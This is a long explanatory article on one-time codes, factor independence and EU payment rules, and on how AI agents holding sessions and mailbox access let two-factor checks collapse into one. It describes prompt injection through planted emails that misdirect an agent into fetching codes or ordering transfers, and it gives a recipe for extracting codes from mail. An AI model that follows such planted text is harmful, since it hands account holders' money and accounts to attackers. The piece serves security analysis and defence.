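# One-time codes sent to channels an AI agent can read

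## One-time codes and the checks that use them

A one-time code is a short number or string, usually six digits, that a website or app asks for as proof of identity. It works only once, or for a few minutes at most. The user gets it by email, by text message or from an authenticator app, which displays a new code every 30 seconds. Many services ask for a code at login. Some ask again when a logged-in user tries to do something that would be harmful if the wrong person did it, such as sending earnings to a different bank account.

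One-time codes are a response to the weakness of passwords. In *HOTP*, M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005) wrote that most internet applications still relied on weak authentication and that few people used a second proof of identity, partly because it meant carrying an expensive single-purpose device. They proposed a free, public algorithm that any manufacturer could build into the kinds of devices people already owned. Today's authenticator apps use an algorithm derived from it.

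### Three kinds of proof

Security engineers sort proofs of identity into three kinds, called factors: something the user knows (a password), something the user has (a phone or a hardware key) and something the user is (a fingerprint or a face). Two proofs of the same kind count as one factor. *Digital Identity Model*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines for government systems, treats a PIN and a password as a single factor because the user knows both.

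A one-time code counts as something the user has, even though anyone who reads it knows it, because knowing the code is indirect evidence of possession. Nobody could have known the code a minute earlier, so whoever knows it now presumably has the phone that received it or the app that computed it. The code adds protection beyond a password only if obtaining the password does not also give, or ease, access to the code, a property called factor independence.

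### Login codes and step-up checks

The user enters a login code right after the password. If both are correct, the server opens a session and gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) advise services to end sessions after 24 hours if login requires two factors, and after 30 days if it requires only one. Until a session ends, anyone who copies the cookie or sits down at the user's unlocked laptop can use the account.

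A step-up check limits the damage by requiring an extra proof within an open session, before a sensitive action. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, recommends asking for credentials again before such actions, to defend against stolen sessions and hostile websites that make a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) sets out a standard way for a server to tell an app that the login behind a request is too weak or too old.

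According to GitHub's *Sudo mode*, the code-hosting site requires logged-in users to authenticate again before actions such as deleting the account, changing its email address, creating an access token or viewing the recovery codes. They can use a password, a passkey, a security key or a code from an authenticator app, and users who log in through another company's account can have a code emailed to them. GitHub does not accept codes sent by text message for this check. One successful check covers every protected action for two hours, not just the one that triggered the prompt. Each protected action restarts the clock, so a user who keeps making sensitive changes may not see the prompt again all day.

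Take a simpler case, a seller on an online marketplace who wants to be paid into a new bank account.

1. The seller, logged in since the morning, clicks "change payout account". The browser sends the request along with the session cookie.
2. The server finds a valid session. It also finds that this action needs a step-up check and that the session has not passed one recently. It holds the request back and returns a page asking for a code.
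3. The server draws a random six-digit number, stores it with an expiry time, and sends it to the phone number or email address on file.
4. The seller opens the message, reads the number and types it into the page.
5. The browser submits the number with the same cookie. The server compares it with the stored one and checks that it has not expired, that nobody has used it already, and that the account has not run up too many wrong guesses.
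6. If everything is in order, the server cancels the code, records that the session has passed the check, and shows the form for the new bank details.

With an authenticator app, the server calculates the code the app should be showing and compares it with what the seller typed, so it doesn't need to send a code.

Services implement these checks differently. The payments company Clover requires a verification code before the user can open the page with the "Change bank account" button, and it sends an email once the change has gone through (*Update developer bank account information*). Gravy Work's *How to update bank account information* describes a screen with a "Send Code" button and a six-digit code sent by text message. Stripe, another payments company, emails a link instead of a code. The user must click the link on the same device and in the same browser where they began the change,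 and may also have to enter the old bank details (*Update existing bank account information*). The same-browser condition presumably makes the email less useful to a thief reading it on another computer.

### Codes that the service sends

The server generates each emailed or texted code at random, so the code bears no relation to the user, the account or any earlier code. An outsider can't compute it and has to either guess it or read it somewhere, most obviously in the delivery channel, the inbox or message store where the user finds it.

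Temoshok and colleagues require codes sent to a phone to have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. They also require a limit on wrong guesses, since six digits allow only a million possibilities. Requesting a new code must not reset the count of failures, or an attacker could keep guessing indefinitely by requesting more codes. They do not accept email for this purpose, though many services use it in much the same way.

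NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* generally requires a service to disable an authentication method after no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting it right. Services may set a lower limit, but an attacker who can read the inbox doesn't need to guess.

### Codes that an app computes

An authenticator app calculates codes on the phone instead of receiving them in messages, so it works even in flight mode. The app and the service share a secret, called the seed, and run the same calculation on it. The service creates the seed when the user sets up the app and usually displays it as a QR code for the phone to scan. After that, the seed stays the same, and only the calculation's second input, the counter, changes.

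Two public specifications define the calculation. HOTP, or RFC 4226 (RFCs are the numbered technical documents of the internet's engineering community), dates from 2005 and uses a counter that goes up by one with each code. In symbols, with K for the seed and C for the counter:

HOTP(K, C) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, C))

HMAC-SHA-1 is a keyed hash function that mixes the seed and the counter into 20 bytes that look random to anyone without the seed. Because 20 bytes is too long to type comfortably, a truncation step shortens the output. It reads the lower half of the last byte as a number from 0 to 15, then takes four bytes starting at that position. It sets the first bit of those four bytes to zero, because some processors would otherwise read the result as a negative number. The six-digit code is the remainder when the resulting number is divided by one million.

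The trouble with a counter that advances on each use is that the two sides can drift apart. If somebody presses the button on a token and never submits the code, the token is one ahead of the server, which then has to try several future values to find a match. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, replaced the count of uses with a count of time. TOTP, or RFC 6238, is HOTP with the counter

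T = (current Unix time − T0) / X, rounded down,

where Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, T0 is normally zero and X is normally 30 seconds. Any two devices with roughly correct clocks will agree on T without exchanging a word.

Both specifications include test values computed from the same seed, the text "12345678901234567890", so a reader can follow one code from start to finish. This example uses a time of 59 seconds after the start of 1970.

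| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Seed, in hexadecimal | 3132333435363738393031323334353637383930 |
| Counter: 59 / 30, rounded down | 1 |
| HMAC-SHA-1 of seed and counter | 75a48a19d4cbe100644e8ac1397eea747a2d33ab |
| Last byte, and its lower half | ab, so b, which is 11 |
| Four bytes from position 11, counting from 0 | c1397eea |
| The same with the first bit set to zero | 41397eea |
| In decimal | 1094287082 |
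| Remainder after dividing by 1,000,000 | 287082 |

The app shows 287082. (The test table in RFC 6238 lists 94287082 for this moment because it uses eight-digit codes.) One second later, the counter becomes 2 and the code changes to 359152.

The server holds the same seed and repeats the calculation when the user's code arrives. It has to allow for delay, because a code read at second 59 may arrive at second 61, when the server's calculation gives a different number. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend accepting codes from at most one step back to allow for network delay. With that setting, and clocks that agree, a code expires at most a minute after it first appears. A server may also allow for clock error. In their example, accepting codes from up to two steps back would cover a drift of up to 89 seconds. Each extra step that the server accepts gives a guesser one more number that would work.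 Once a code has been accepted, the server must refuse it if it is sent again, even if its 30 seconds are not up.

In their security analysis of HOTP, M'Raihi and colleagues concluded that an attacker who had collected many past codes would do no significantly better at predicting new ones than someone guessing at random. But anyone who copies the seed can compute every future code until the user or the service replaces the seed, and the original keeps working normally. The service also has to keep a usable copy of the seed. It can store a password in scrambled form because it only needs to check it, but it must use the actual seed to calculate codes. NIST therefore requires strict limits on which software at the service can access the seeds.

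### What a correct code tells the service

Unless it was guessed, a correct code shows that someone read the delivery channel while the code was valid or computed the code from the seed. The person or program that entered the code either did this or got the code from someone who had. According to NIST, a successful authentication shows "possession and control" of the means of proof attached to the account.

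A correct code does not show who typed it. The digits 287082 are the same whether they come from the account's owner, a relative who has picked up her phone, or a caller who has persuaded her to read them aloud. M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledged that a third party who sees an app code before its owner has used it can use it first. The digits alone also do not show that any person was present.

The protections that Temoshok and colleagues describe are meant to stop theft. The guidelines state that they are not meant to stop users from willingly giving their secrets away, which few technical controls can detect. They also allow for some sharing, since a family may have one phone that receives everybody's codes. A service that follows all the rules can therefore still accept a code from someone other than the account holder. That seems reasonable as long as handing over a code is an occasional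 favour between people.

### Agents, connectors and prompt injection

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that carries out tasks for a user by operating websites, apps and tools. It reads a page, takes an action such as clicking or typing, looks at the result and continues. One example is OpenAI's Codex app, which in October 2026 had a "Work" mode with a built-in browser and tools for operating a computer. Browser Use offers agents that work in cloud browsers. Many of the tasks people want an agent to do require logging in. Browser Use's guide *How to Authenticate AI Web Agents* mentions checking email, managing a calendar and returning a purchase. It describes copying the cookies from the user's browser into the agent's, so that websites treat the agent as the user. It also explains how to supply an agent with one-time codes.

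Agents can also reach accounts without a browser by using a connector. This is a standing permission that lets an agent read or act in an account, such as a mailbox, through the provider's programming interface. After the user approves it once, the agent can search the mailbox without knowing the password.

Reading messages from other people exposes an agent to prompt injection, which is text planted in a page or message that the agent mistakes for instructions from its user. This can happen because the user's request and the page's contents both reach the language model as text, and the model cannot always tell which sentences to obey. An attacker might email a fake delivery notice containing an instruction to forward the latest security code to a certain address.

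An agent could take the marketplace seller's place, with a copy of the seller's cookies and a connector to the mailbox. When it clicks "change payout account", the server emails a code, which the agent finds and enters. The server receives a valid cookie and then a correct code, just as it would from the seller.

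## What it means for two factors to be independent

In the marketplace example, the same agent supplies both the cookie and the code. Anyone who can steer that agent can produce both, so the code adds little protection against that person beyond the cookie.

Factor independence, the requirement that getting one proof must not give or ease access to the other, has an exact form in probability theory. Let A be the event that an attacker obtains the password or the session, and B the event that the attacker obtains the code. The factors are independent if

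P(B | A) = P(B),

which means that an attacker who already has the password is no likelier to get the code than one who starts with nothing. It follows that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Both probabilities are small, so their product is far smaller than either, and two-factor login gets its strength from that multiplication.

Independence can fail because one factor leads to the other. If someone uses the same password for her bank and her mailbox, an attacker who learns it can also read the emailed codes. Independence can also fail because a single event exposes both factors, even though neither leads to the other. A thief who takes a bag containing a laptop and a phone may get both factors at once. Likewise, anyone who misdirects an agent with an open session and access to the inbox can use both.

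Whether two factors are independent also depends on the attacker. A password and a texted code may be independent against a criminal abroad but not against a housemate who has watched the user type the password and knows her phone's PIN. Once she connects an agent, the possible attackers also include anyone who can get instructions to it.

### Steps, kinds and devices

People often judge a login by how many steps it has, which is easier to check than whether the steps are independent. A site that asks for a password and then for the name of a first pet has two steps, but the user knows both answers, and a convincing caller can get both in one phone call. GitHub's check before sensitive actions accepts the account password, so a user who logged in with that password can pass the check by entering it again.

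Using two different kinds of factor is better but doesn't guarantee independence either. A bank card is something the customer has, and its PIN is something she knows. If she writes the PIN on a slip of paper and keeps it next to the card, a pickpocket gets both. The text of new payment rules that the Council of the European Union (2026) agreed with the European Parliament gives much the same example of gross negligence: keeping credentials beside the payment instrument in a form that others can easily find.

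Counting devices is an unreliable way to tell whether two factors are independent. If a laptop displays a phone's messages, someone at the laptop can read the codes without touching the phone. But a single phone can keep a banking app's secrets in a part of the hardware that other apps can't read, so malware that steals a password from the browser still can't read them.

### Independence in European payment law

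The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment companies in the EU to keep authentication factors independent. It sets the technical standards for strong customer authentication, the EU's term for a check that uses at least two factors, or "elements". The check applies when customers open a payment account online, start an electronic payment, or do anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud.

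Article 9 defines independence by requiring payment companies to take measures to ensure that, "in terms of technology, algorithms and parameters", the breach of one element "does not compromise the reliability of the other elements". This is close to the everyday definition above, but the duty falls on the company, not the customer, and concerns only the technical design, so it does not cover a PIN written on a slip of paper.

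The rest of Article 9 covers "multi-purpose" devices such as phones, which a customer may use for several elements at once. The company must reduce the risk from a compromised device. Its measures must include separate secure environments for software on the device, ways to make sure that neither the customer nor anyone else has altered the software or device, and ways to limit the damage if somebody has. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards for the industry, welcomed this approach because it allows both factors to be on one phone, tablet or PC.

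Article 4 also keeps the factors separate by requiring that a failed remote login or payment check not reveal which element was wrong. Suppose a service used a four-digit PIN and a six-digit code that never changed, and set no limit on guesses. An attacker who could test the PIN first and then the code would need at most 10,000 + 1,000,000 guesses, or about a million, while one who had to get both right at once might need 10,000 × 1,000,000, or ten billion. The article also requires payment companies to block access after at most five consecutive failures, far below the 100 that NIST allows.

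The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts these standards, has issued an opinion on what counts as an element. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EBA publishes Opinion on the elements of strong customer authentication under PSD2* that a payment company must use elements from two different categories and, as a separate requirement, must keep those elements independent of each other.

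Lawmakers considered loosening the second requirement. According to *PSD3 in Focus* (2025), a paper from OneSpan, which sells authentication products, the Commission's 2023 draft of a new Payment Services Regulation would have allowed two elements from the same category as long as they stayed independent. The Council of the European Union and Parliament settled on a narrower exception, which allows a company to use two elements from the same category only if both are from "inherence", the category that covers the customer's physical and behavioural characteristics. Two passwords would still not qualify, even if they were independent. A company that uses two inherence elements must show its national regulator that they are fully independent at all times, and the EBA is to write guidelines on how to judge this.

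The new regulation is not yet law. The Commission proposed it on 28 June 2023, and negotiators held their last political meeting on it on 26 November 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the agreement by 50 votes to 2 in May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. Parliament had still not held its second reading at the start of November, according to the payments specialist Berryman (*Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). PwC (2026) says the new rules will start to apply 21 months after entry into force, so in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The current Article 9 still applies, but its wording may change because the EBA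 must also draft new technical standards.

Article 9 probably does little about agents. A customer who connects an agent to her inbox does not breach the bank's systems, and the bank normally can't see the connection. The European Commission also requires companies to guard against "unauthorised parties" learning a customer's passwords or using her devices. An agent working with her permission is arguably not an unauthorised party, at least until somebody misdirects it.

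### The collapse argument

The case that an agent can undo the protection of a second factor has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent already has the first factor, either an open session or a password it can use.
2. The agent can read the delivery channel.
3. The service accepts a correct code from anyone who submits it.
4. Therefore, whoever directs the agent can pass both checks. For that person, the second factor is a step in the task and not a barrier.

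The person directing the agent is normally the user, but could also be someone who has broken into her account with the agent's provider, or an attacker whose planted text the agent follows. The list leaves out one assumption the conclusion needs, which is that the agent does what this person wants.

Most useful agents meet the condition about sessions and passwords, since an agent that can't log in can't do much with an account. A user can keep an agent from meeting it by not sharing her passwords and by logging the agent out after each task. But an agent with access to her inbox may not need a password, because many sites let users reset a forgotten one by email. An agent with an open session is in exactly the position that step-up checks guard against.

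Whether the agent can read the delivery channel depends on the user's setup. An agent connected to her mailbox can read emailed codes, but it can't read a code on the screen of a hardware token in a drawer. The premise that the agent can read the channel is the easiest one for the user to make false, because she can keep the agent out of the place where the codes arrive without the bank changing anything.

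Services accept a correct code no matter who enters it, but some check other things too. Stripe, for example, requires an emailed link to be opened in the same browser where the change began, though this doesn't hinder an agent that does both in one browser. EU payment companies must also monitor transactions for signs of fraud, such as known scams and malware, so a bank may stop a payment even after a correct code is entered.

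For remote payments, the European Commission also requires dynamic linking. The customer must be told the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and payee. An attacker therefore can't use a code meant for the electricity bill to approve a different transfer. However, a misdirected agent can order the attacker's transfer itself, and the code will match that transfer. If the agent opens the message, the customer may never see the amount or the payee's name.

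#### Phones had already joined the factors

Many people have a banking app, saved passwords and text messages on one phone, so anyone holding that phone unlocked may be able to both log in and read the code. Researchers have shown that synchronising a phone with a computer can expose texted codes to malware on the computer. On this view, agents only continue a loss of independence between the factors that began years ago, as people chose convenience.

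Some users already had both factors on one phone before they connected an agent, so a comparison with two perfectly separate factors would exaggerate what the agent changes. But even for these users, an agent can add attackers who could never have touched the phone. A thief has to get hold of the phone and unlock it, and each theft yields only one phone. Phones also keep apps apart, so a game normally can't read what the banking app stores. A user connects an agent so that it can work across her accounts, and an attacker may be able to reach it with an email sent from anywhere. The same email can go to thousands of people.

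#### The code still stops a stranger with a stolen password

Giving an agent access to the user's inbox doesn't weaken emailed codes against attackers who have no influence over the agent. Suppose a criminal buys a list of leaked passwords and tries one at the user's bank, which emails her a code. The criminal can't read the code, and the agent has no reason to pass it on unless somebody gives it one.

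A user with an agent still has reason to keep her codes on, because the argument that the two factors collapse into one applies only to those who direct the agent.

#### The agent is not an attacker

It may seem odd to call it a security failure when an agent enters a code at the user's request, since the agent has stolen nothing and the user has got what she wanted.

The argument holds even if the agent has no bad intentions. A company might require two keys to open its safe and give them to two employees. If it instead gives both keys to one honest employee, a fraudster has to deceive only one person. The company has lost protection even if the employee never steals anything, and it may not find out until someone attempts the fraud.

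Payment rules and banks also don't exempt an agent from the check because it has good intentions. In *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) concludes that, under the Council's text, a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request can't avoid strong authentication by counting as a merchant-initiated transaction. Such a transaction is a payment, like a subscription fee, that the seller collects under a standing agreement. The exemption covers only payments made without the payer's involvement, so the agent faces the same check as its user. Royal Bank of Canada has gone further and decided to block third-party personal agents from its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). That protects customers from misdirected agents but also shuts out agents that are doing what their users want.

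#### Permission prompts and refusals are barriers too

An agent may ask the user before it changes bank details, and the model behind it may refuse an instruction that looks like fraud. Either can stop an attack even though the second factor no longer provides a barrier, so "not a barrier" in the conclusion is too strong if it means that nothing stands in the attacker's way.

The difference matters because the bank can't check whether the agent asked for permission, or whether the user read the question before she clicked "allow". The model that has to refuse is also the one the attacker is trying to mislead. If planted text leads it to treat a transfer as part of the user's request, it is unlikely to refuse when the user needs it to.

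A permission prompt can do better if separate software displays it and planted text can't alter it. If the prompt appears on the user's phone and shows the new account number, she has a chance to notice the fraud, and the prompt provides much of the protection that the code was supposed to provide. But she still has to read it, and she will probably stop reading the prompts if the agent sends 30 a day.

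### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how much a shared route can matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that over a year an attacker has a probability p = 0.02 of getting a user's password and a probability q = 0.03 of getting her codes, and that these failures are independent. The probability of a takeover is

pq = 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000.

Now the user connects an agent that can reach both factors. Let r = 0.01 be the probability that someone misdirects it into giving up the account. The account can fall in two ways. With probability r, the attacker succeeds through the agent. With probability 1 − r, the agent stays safe, and the attacker still has to get both factors separately. The total is

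r + (1 − r)pq = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0006 = 0.010594,

or about 106 in 10,000, nearly 18 times the earlier figure. Almost all of it comes from r. In this example, making the password or the codes harder to steal would hardly help.

Adding the agent means the two factors are no longer independent. Before the agent, an attacker who had the password had a 3% chance of also getting the code. Afterwards, an attacker who has the first factor, whether through the agent or by stealing the password, has a chance of 0.010594 / 0.0298, or about 36%.

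| Set-up | Formula | Probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Password only, no agent | p | 0.0200 |
| Password and code, no agent | pq | 0.0006 |
| Password only, agent has the session | r + (1 − r)p | 0.0298 |
| Password and code, agent reaches both | r + (1 − r)pq | 0.0106 |
| Password and code, agent has the session only | rq + (1 − r)pq | 0.0009 |

A one-time code cuts the risk from 0.0298 to 0.0106 even when the agent can reach both factors, because it still stops strangers with stolen passwords. If the agent can't read the codes, the risk falls to 0.0009, because an attacker who misdirects the agent then has to get the code some other way.

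Permission prompts and refusals lower r. If they stopped nine misdirections out of ten, r would be 0.001 and the total risk about 0.0016, still more than twice the risk without an agent. The agent would add less risk than already existed only if r were below pq, which is about 0.0006. That threshold is hard to meet because two good factors make pq very small.

However, the two factors may not have been independent even without an agent, because a fake login page can ask for the password and the code in one visit. Suppose that half of the attackers who got the password also got the code. The risk without an agent would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and adding the agent would raise it to about 0.02, which is a doubling instead of an 18-fold increase. This gives some support to the objection about phones, since the relative change is smaller when the factors already overlap more. The absolute increase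 is about one percentage point in both cases.

This heavily simplified model assumes that a misdirected agent always succeeds and that misdirection is independent of the other failures, so 0.0106 is not an estimate for a real account.

### Account access graphs

The calculation covers one bank account and one agent, but real users have dozens of accounts, many of which give access to others. Hammann, Radomirović, Sasse and Basin (2019) proposed mapping these connections in an account access graph. Each point in the graph is an account or a means of getting into one, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Arrows show what gives access to what.

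The graph combines routes in two ways. With AND, a person needs every item, as in two-factor login. With OR, any one item is enough, as when an account offers a recovery email for users who forget their password. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) uses such graphs to score the security of real users' accounts. An AND gets the score of its strongest part, because an attacker has to defeat that one too. An OR gets the score of its weakest part, because an attacker will choose the easiest way in. The study also uses the graphs to assess accessibility. A recovery option makes the owner less likely to be locked out, but it also gives an attacker another route.

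A user might keep her bank password in a password manager and get the bank's codes by email. If she lets an agent use the manager and read the mailbox, her graph changes as follows.

| To get into or obtain | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Bank password AND emailed code | The same |
| Bank password | Password manager | Password manager OR agent |
| Emailed code | Mailbox | Mailbox OR agent |
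| Password manager | Master password AND laptop | The same |
| Mailbox | Mailbox password AND phone | The same |
| Agent | Not in the graph | Login to the agent's account OR planted text that it obeys |

The bank's own line is the same in both columns. It asks for a password and a code, as before. The change appears when the lower lines are put into it. Write M for the password manager, E for the mailbox and G for the agent. Before, the bank account required M AND E. Afterwards it requires

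(M OR G) AND (E OR G), which is the same as G OR (M AND E).

The agent alone is now a complete route to the bank, alongside the old route through the manager and the mailbox. The probability formula has the same structure, with r for G and pq for M AND E. An easy mistake is to work out the risk for each factor separately, including the agent in both, and then multiply the results. The separate risks are 0.0298 for the password and 0.0397 for the code, and their product is about 0.0012, roughly a ninth of the correct answer. The product is too low because both risks include the same agent, so they are not independent.

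The scores fall as well. Suppose, again with invented values, that the manager scores 3, the mailbox 2 and the agent 1. Before the agent has access to both, the bank account scores 3, the higher of 3 and 2. Afterwards, each factor can be reached by a route that scores 1, so the bank account scores 1. The scoring is crude, since two weak factors score no higher than one, but it shows where the weak point is.

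It also shows that the order and number of connections matter. If the user had connected only the mailbox, the bank account would still score 3, because an attacker who controlled the agent would lack the bank password. Access to the password manager gives the attacker that last missing piece. The user may well grant these permissions on different days and for different tasks, each reasonable, without seeing a screen that describes the two together.

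Connecting only the mailbox no longer protects the bank account if the bank lets customers reset their passwords by email. Getting the password then requires M OR E, so getting into the account requires (M OR E) AND E, which simplifies to E. Anyone with access to the mailbox can therefore get into the account, and a mailbox connector gives the agent both factors.

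## Codes sent by email

Many websites besides the bank in the last example reset passwords by email, and they send more to the inbox than codes.

Login codes and step-up codes are less powerful than sign-in links and password-reset links, because a site normally sends the codes only after someone has entered the password or opened a session. The links require neither. To use a sign-in link, also called a magic link, the user enters her address on the login page and clicks the link in the email, which logs her in without a password. A reset link lets whoever opens it choose a new password. Anyone who knows the address can request either kind of link, so a stranger is kept out only because he can't read the email.

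An agent with access to a user's mailbox can reach even accounts that the user never mentioned to it. She may have given the agent access only to sort newsletters or find a hotel booking, but old receipts and welcome messages show where else she has accounts.

### How much the inbox opens

In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter tested 50 major websites in six industries between August and October 2024. They created accounts, logged in and pretended to have forgotten the password. Where a site offered two-factor login, they switched it on and repeated these steps. They then wrote each site's rules as a logical formula and simplified it, just as (M OR E) AND E simplifies to E.

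Of the 50 sites, 49 allowed login with a single factor and 33 offered two-factor login. The table shows the number of sites where one channel was enough to get into the account, including by resetting the password.

| What the person can read | Two-factor login off (49 sites) | Two-factor login on (33 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Email only | 44 | 6 |
| Text messages only | 31 | 9 |
| Authenticator app only | 4 | 2 |

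Email logs a person straight in at only 8 of the 49 sites. Password resets account for the other 36.

With two-factor login on, 18 of the 33 sites still let a person reset the password by email alone. If the second factor is on the user's phone, an attacker who resets the password also needs the phone to log in. But six of the 18 sites accept an emailed code as the second factor, so access to the user's email is enough to get into the account. Another six sites accept emailed codes but don't let email alone reset the password.

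Email gives access to more accounts with ordinary settings than any other channel, although text messages give access to slightly more of the accounts with two-factor login. A user can block most of the access her inbox gives by turning on two-factor login and getting the codes somewhere else. She usually has to turn it on herself, since only one of the 33 sites required a second factor from the start.

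The study covered only fifty sites and left out the background checks that some sites run, such as whether a login comes from a familiar device. These checks may stop a criminal who has broken into the mailbox from abroad, but they are less likely to stop an agent working in the user's own browser.

Email recovery has long been this common. Wang and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by Bonneau and Preibusch in which 80% of 150 sites reset passwords by email. In 2018, Li, Wang and Sun examined 239 of the world's busiest sites for *Email as a Master Key* and found that email alone was enough to reset the password at 89.1% of them. They judged that someone with access only to the inbox could take over accounts at 81.1%. At some of the others, the attacker would have lacked the username or the site would have blocked an unusual login. An agent could often find the username in old mail.

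Financial sites were the exception in 2018. None of the six that Li and colleagues examined reset a password by email alone. The sample was small, partly because most online banks don't let outsiders open an account. But it suggests that the bank in the earlier example, where access to the mailbox is enough to get into the account, is less typical than a shop or social network that works the same way.

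Stronger logins haven't removed the problem, because users still lose their phones and forget their passwords. In *Lost & Found*, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) tested account recovery at 22 popular sites that support more than one factor and found at least one weakness at every site. The weaknesses include recovery without a second factor and recovery links or codes that stay valid for a week. Someone who gets into the mailbox days after the user requested such a link could still use it. They also found that sites favour email for security alerts, so a warning about an account takeover may go to the same mailbox the intruder used.

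### Ways for an agent to read the code

A mailbox connector gives the agent the most direct access. Browser Use's *2FA*, a guide for developers, explains how to connect an existing Gmail account through a service called Composio so that the agent can read the account's messages to find codes. A connector normally lets the agent read old mail as well as new, from every sender.

If the agent's browser is already logged in to webmail, the agent can open the mailbox in another tab and read the message without a connector. Browser Use recommends saved browser profiles, which keep the cookies from an earlier login so that the agent can skip the code next time. If the user logged in to her email in the same profile, the agent can access her email too. She may not think of this as giving it access to her mail, because she never approved a request that mentioned mail.

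According to *Gmail just made copying 2FA codes much less annoying* (Keverenge, 2026), Gmail's phone apps now display emailed codes on a button in the list of messages. An agent operating the phone could read a code there without opening the email. The web version did not have the button in September.

A forwarding rule gives the agent less access than opening the whole mailbox to it. The user has her email provider copy certain messages to an address the agent can read. Browser Use suggests forwarding everything from a sender such as noreply@bank.com, so that the rest of the mailbox, including other companies' codes, stays private. But if the bank sends its reset links from the same address, the rule forwards those too.

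Finally, the agent can have a programmatic mailbox, an address that software creates and reads without a person. Browser Use gives each session one by default. The agent can sign up for a service with that address and read the code sent there, but it doesn't see email sent to the user's own address.

### From the request to the submitted code

Nylas, a company that sells programmatic access to email, publishes a recipe for fetching codes. Applied to the seller's payout account, it works like this:

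1. The agent clicks "change payout account", and the marketplace emails a code. The program running the agent waits for it, by default for up to 60 seconds.
2. Nylas notifies the program of every message that arrives in the mailbox.
3. The program checks whether the sender's address belongs to the marketplace and whether the subject contains a word such as "code" or "verification". It ignores everything else.
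4. It fetches the matching message, strips out the formatting and looks for four to eight digits shortly after a word such as "code" or "passcode". If it finds none, it looks for any six-digit number, and then for any number of four to eight digits.
5. If that fails too, it sends the first 4,000 characters to a small language model with instructions to return the code and nothing else.
6. The program passes the code to the waiting agent, which types it into the page and submits it.

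The order of the searches matters. Suppose the message reads "Payout request 20261130. Your code is: 604913." The first search finds 604913. The loosest one, used alone, would have picked the request number.

Nylas warns that codes typically expire after 5 to 15 minutes and that the inbox may still hold an old code from an earlier attempt, so the program should use the newest one. The program should also limit its retries, because repeatedly requesting codes looks like an attack and may get its address blocked. Nylas advises developers never to log the codes, since they are credentials.

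This recipe is for a mailbox that belongs to the agent, but a similar process works on a person's mailbox. Barraclough's *Why AI Agents Need Email Addresses*, a guide for another Nylas tool, describes a single command that finds the latest code in a connected Gmail or Outlook account. The guide also covers sign-in links and password resets. An agent that has lost access to a service can request a reset, find the link in the mailbox and use it to regain access, which Barraclough calls a "self-healing capability". Li and colleagues had described nearly the same sequence as an attack, in which the attacker, rather than the account's owner, wants access.

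*The Future of Email Verification* (Nash, 2026) describes a draft standard for a new email header, a line of technical information that the reader doesn't normally see. The header would contain the code and the address of the website where it is valid. A browser could then refuse to fill in the code on a fake site, which would protect people from phishing. On the real site, the header wouldn't hinder an agent, and the agent could read the code from it without searching or guessing. The draft is at an early stage, and no email program reads the header yet.

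Nash also describes an experimental system for confirming email addresses without sending a code, for example when someone signs up for a service. If the user is logged in to her webmail, the browser and the email provider together verify that the address is hers. An agent working in that browser would presumably pass the check without reading any mail.

### Fetching codes as a product feature

H Company's software for building agents includes a ready-made tool called request_otp. When the agent reaches a page that requires a code, it calls the tool. A separate program on the developer's computer then searches the unread mail, newest first, and extracts a code or confirmation link. The program marks the message as read, so that a second attempt can't pick up the same code, and returns the code or link to the agent. The agent never gets the mailbox password or sees the subject, the sender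 or the rest of the message.

This improves privacy and keeps text planted in other emails away from the agent. It does much less to keep the authentication factors independent, because the agent still gets a code whenever it asks for one, and anyone who misdirects the agent can make it ask. If the program accepts mail from any sender, the agent could also request a password reset at an unrelated site and receive the reset link. A developer can reduce the risk by having the program accept messages only from the site the task concerns.

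The clearest case is AWS Security Agent, from Amazon's cloud computing business. It carries out penetration tests, in which a company has its own application attacked to find weak points. An earlier version of AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing* listed email among the login methods the agent did not support. On 6 August 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the agent now supported it. The agent creates a separate forwarding address for each set of login details, and the customer sets up a rule that forwards the application's emails there. During the test, the agent reads the email and submits the code or follows the link.

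Before August, applications that emailed codes were out of scope because, as AWS explains, the agent could not intercept the messages. The codes blocked even software built to find ways in, until customers gave it access to the channel that delivered them. AWS tells customers to use test accounts rather than personal or administrative ones, which limits the damage if something goes wrong. Aikido's *Handling Email Verification & Magic Links* describes a similar rival product, an agent that watches a specially created mailbox for login codes and links.

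All these companies are describing their own products, so their documentation is good evidence that they support the function but poor evidence of how reliably it works. OpenAI's and xAI's consumer agents can now use emailed login codes too, but 字母榜's *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), an article in the Chinese press, reports that xAI's Grok Bot failed to sign up for one service in October because it couldn't get the link behind a button in the email. Such failures are not a safeguard, since the next version may well be able to get the link.

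### Why read-only access doesn't help

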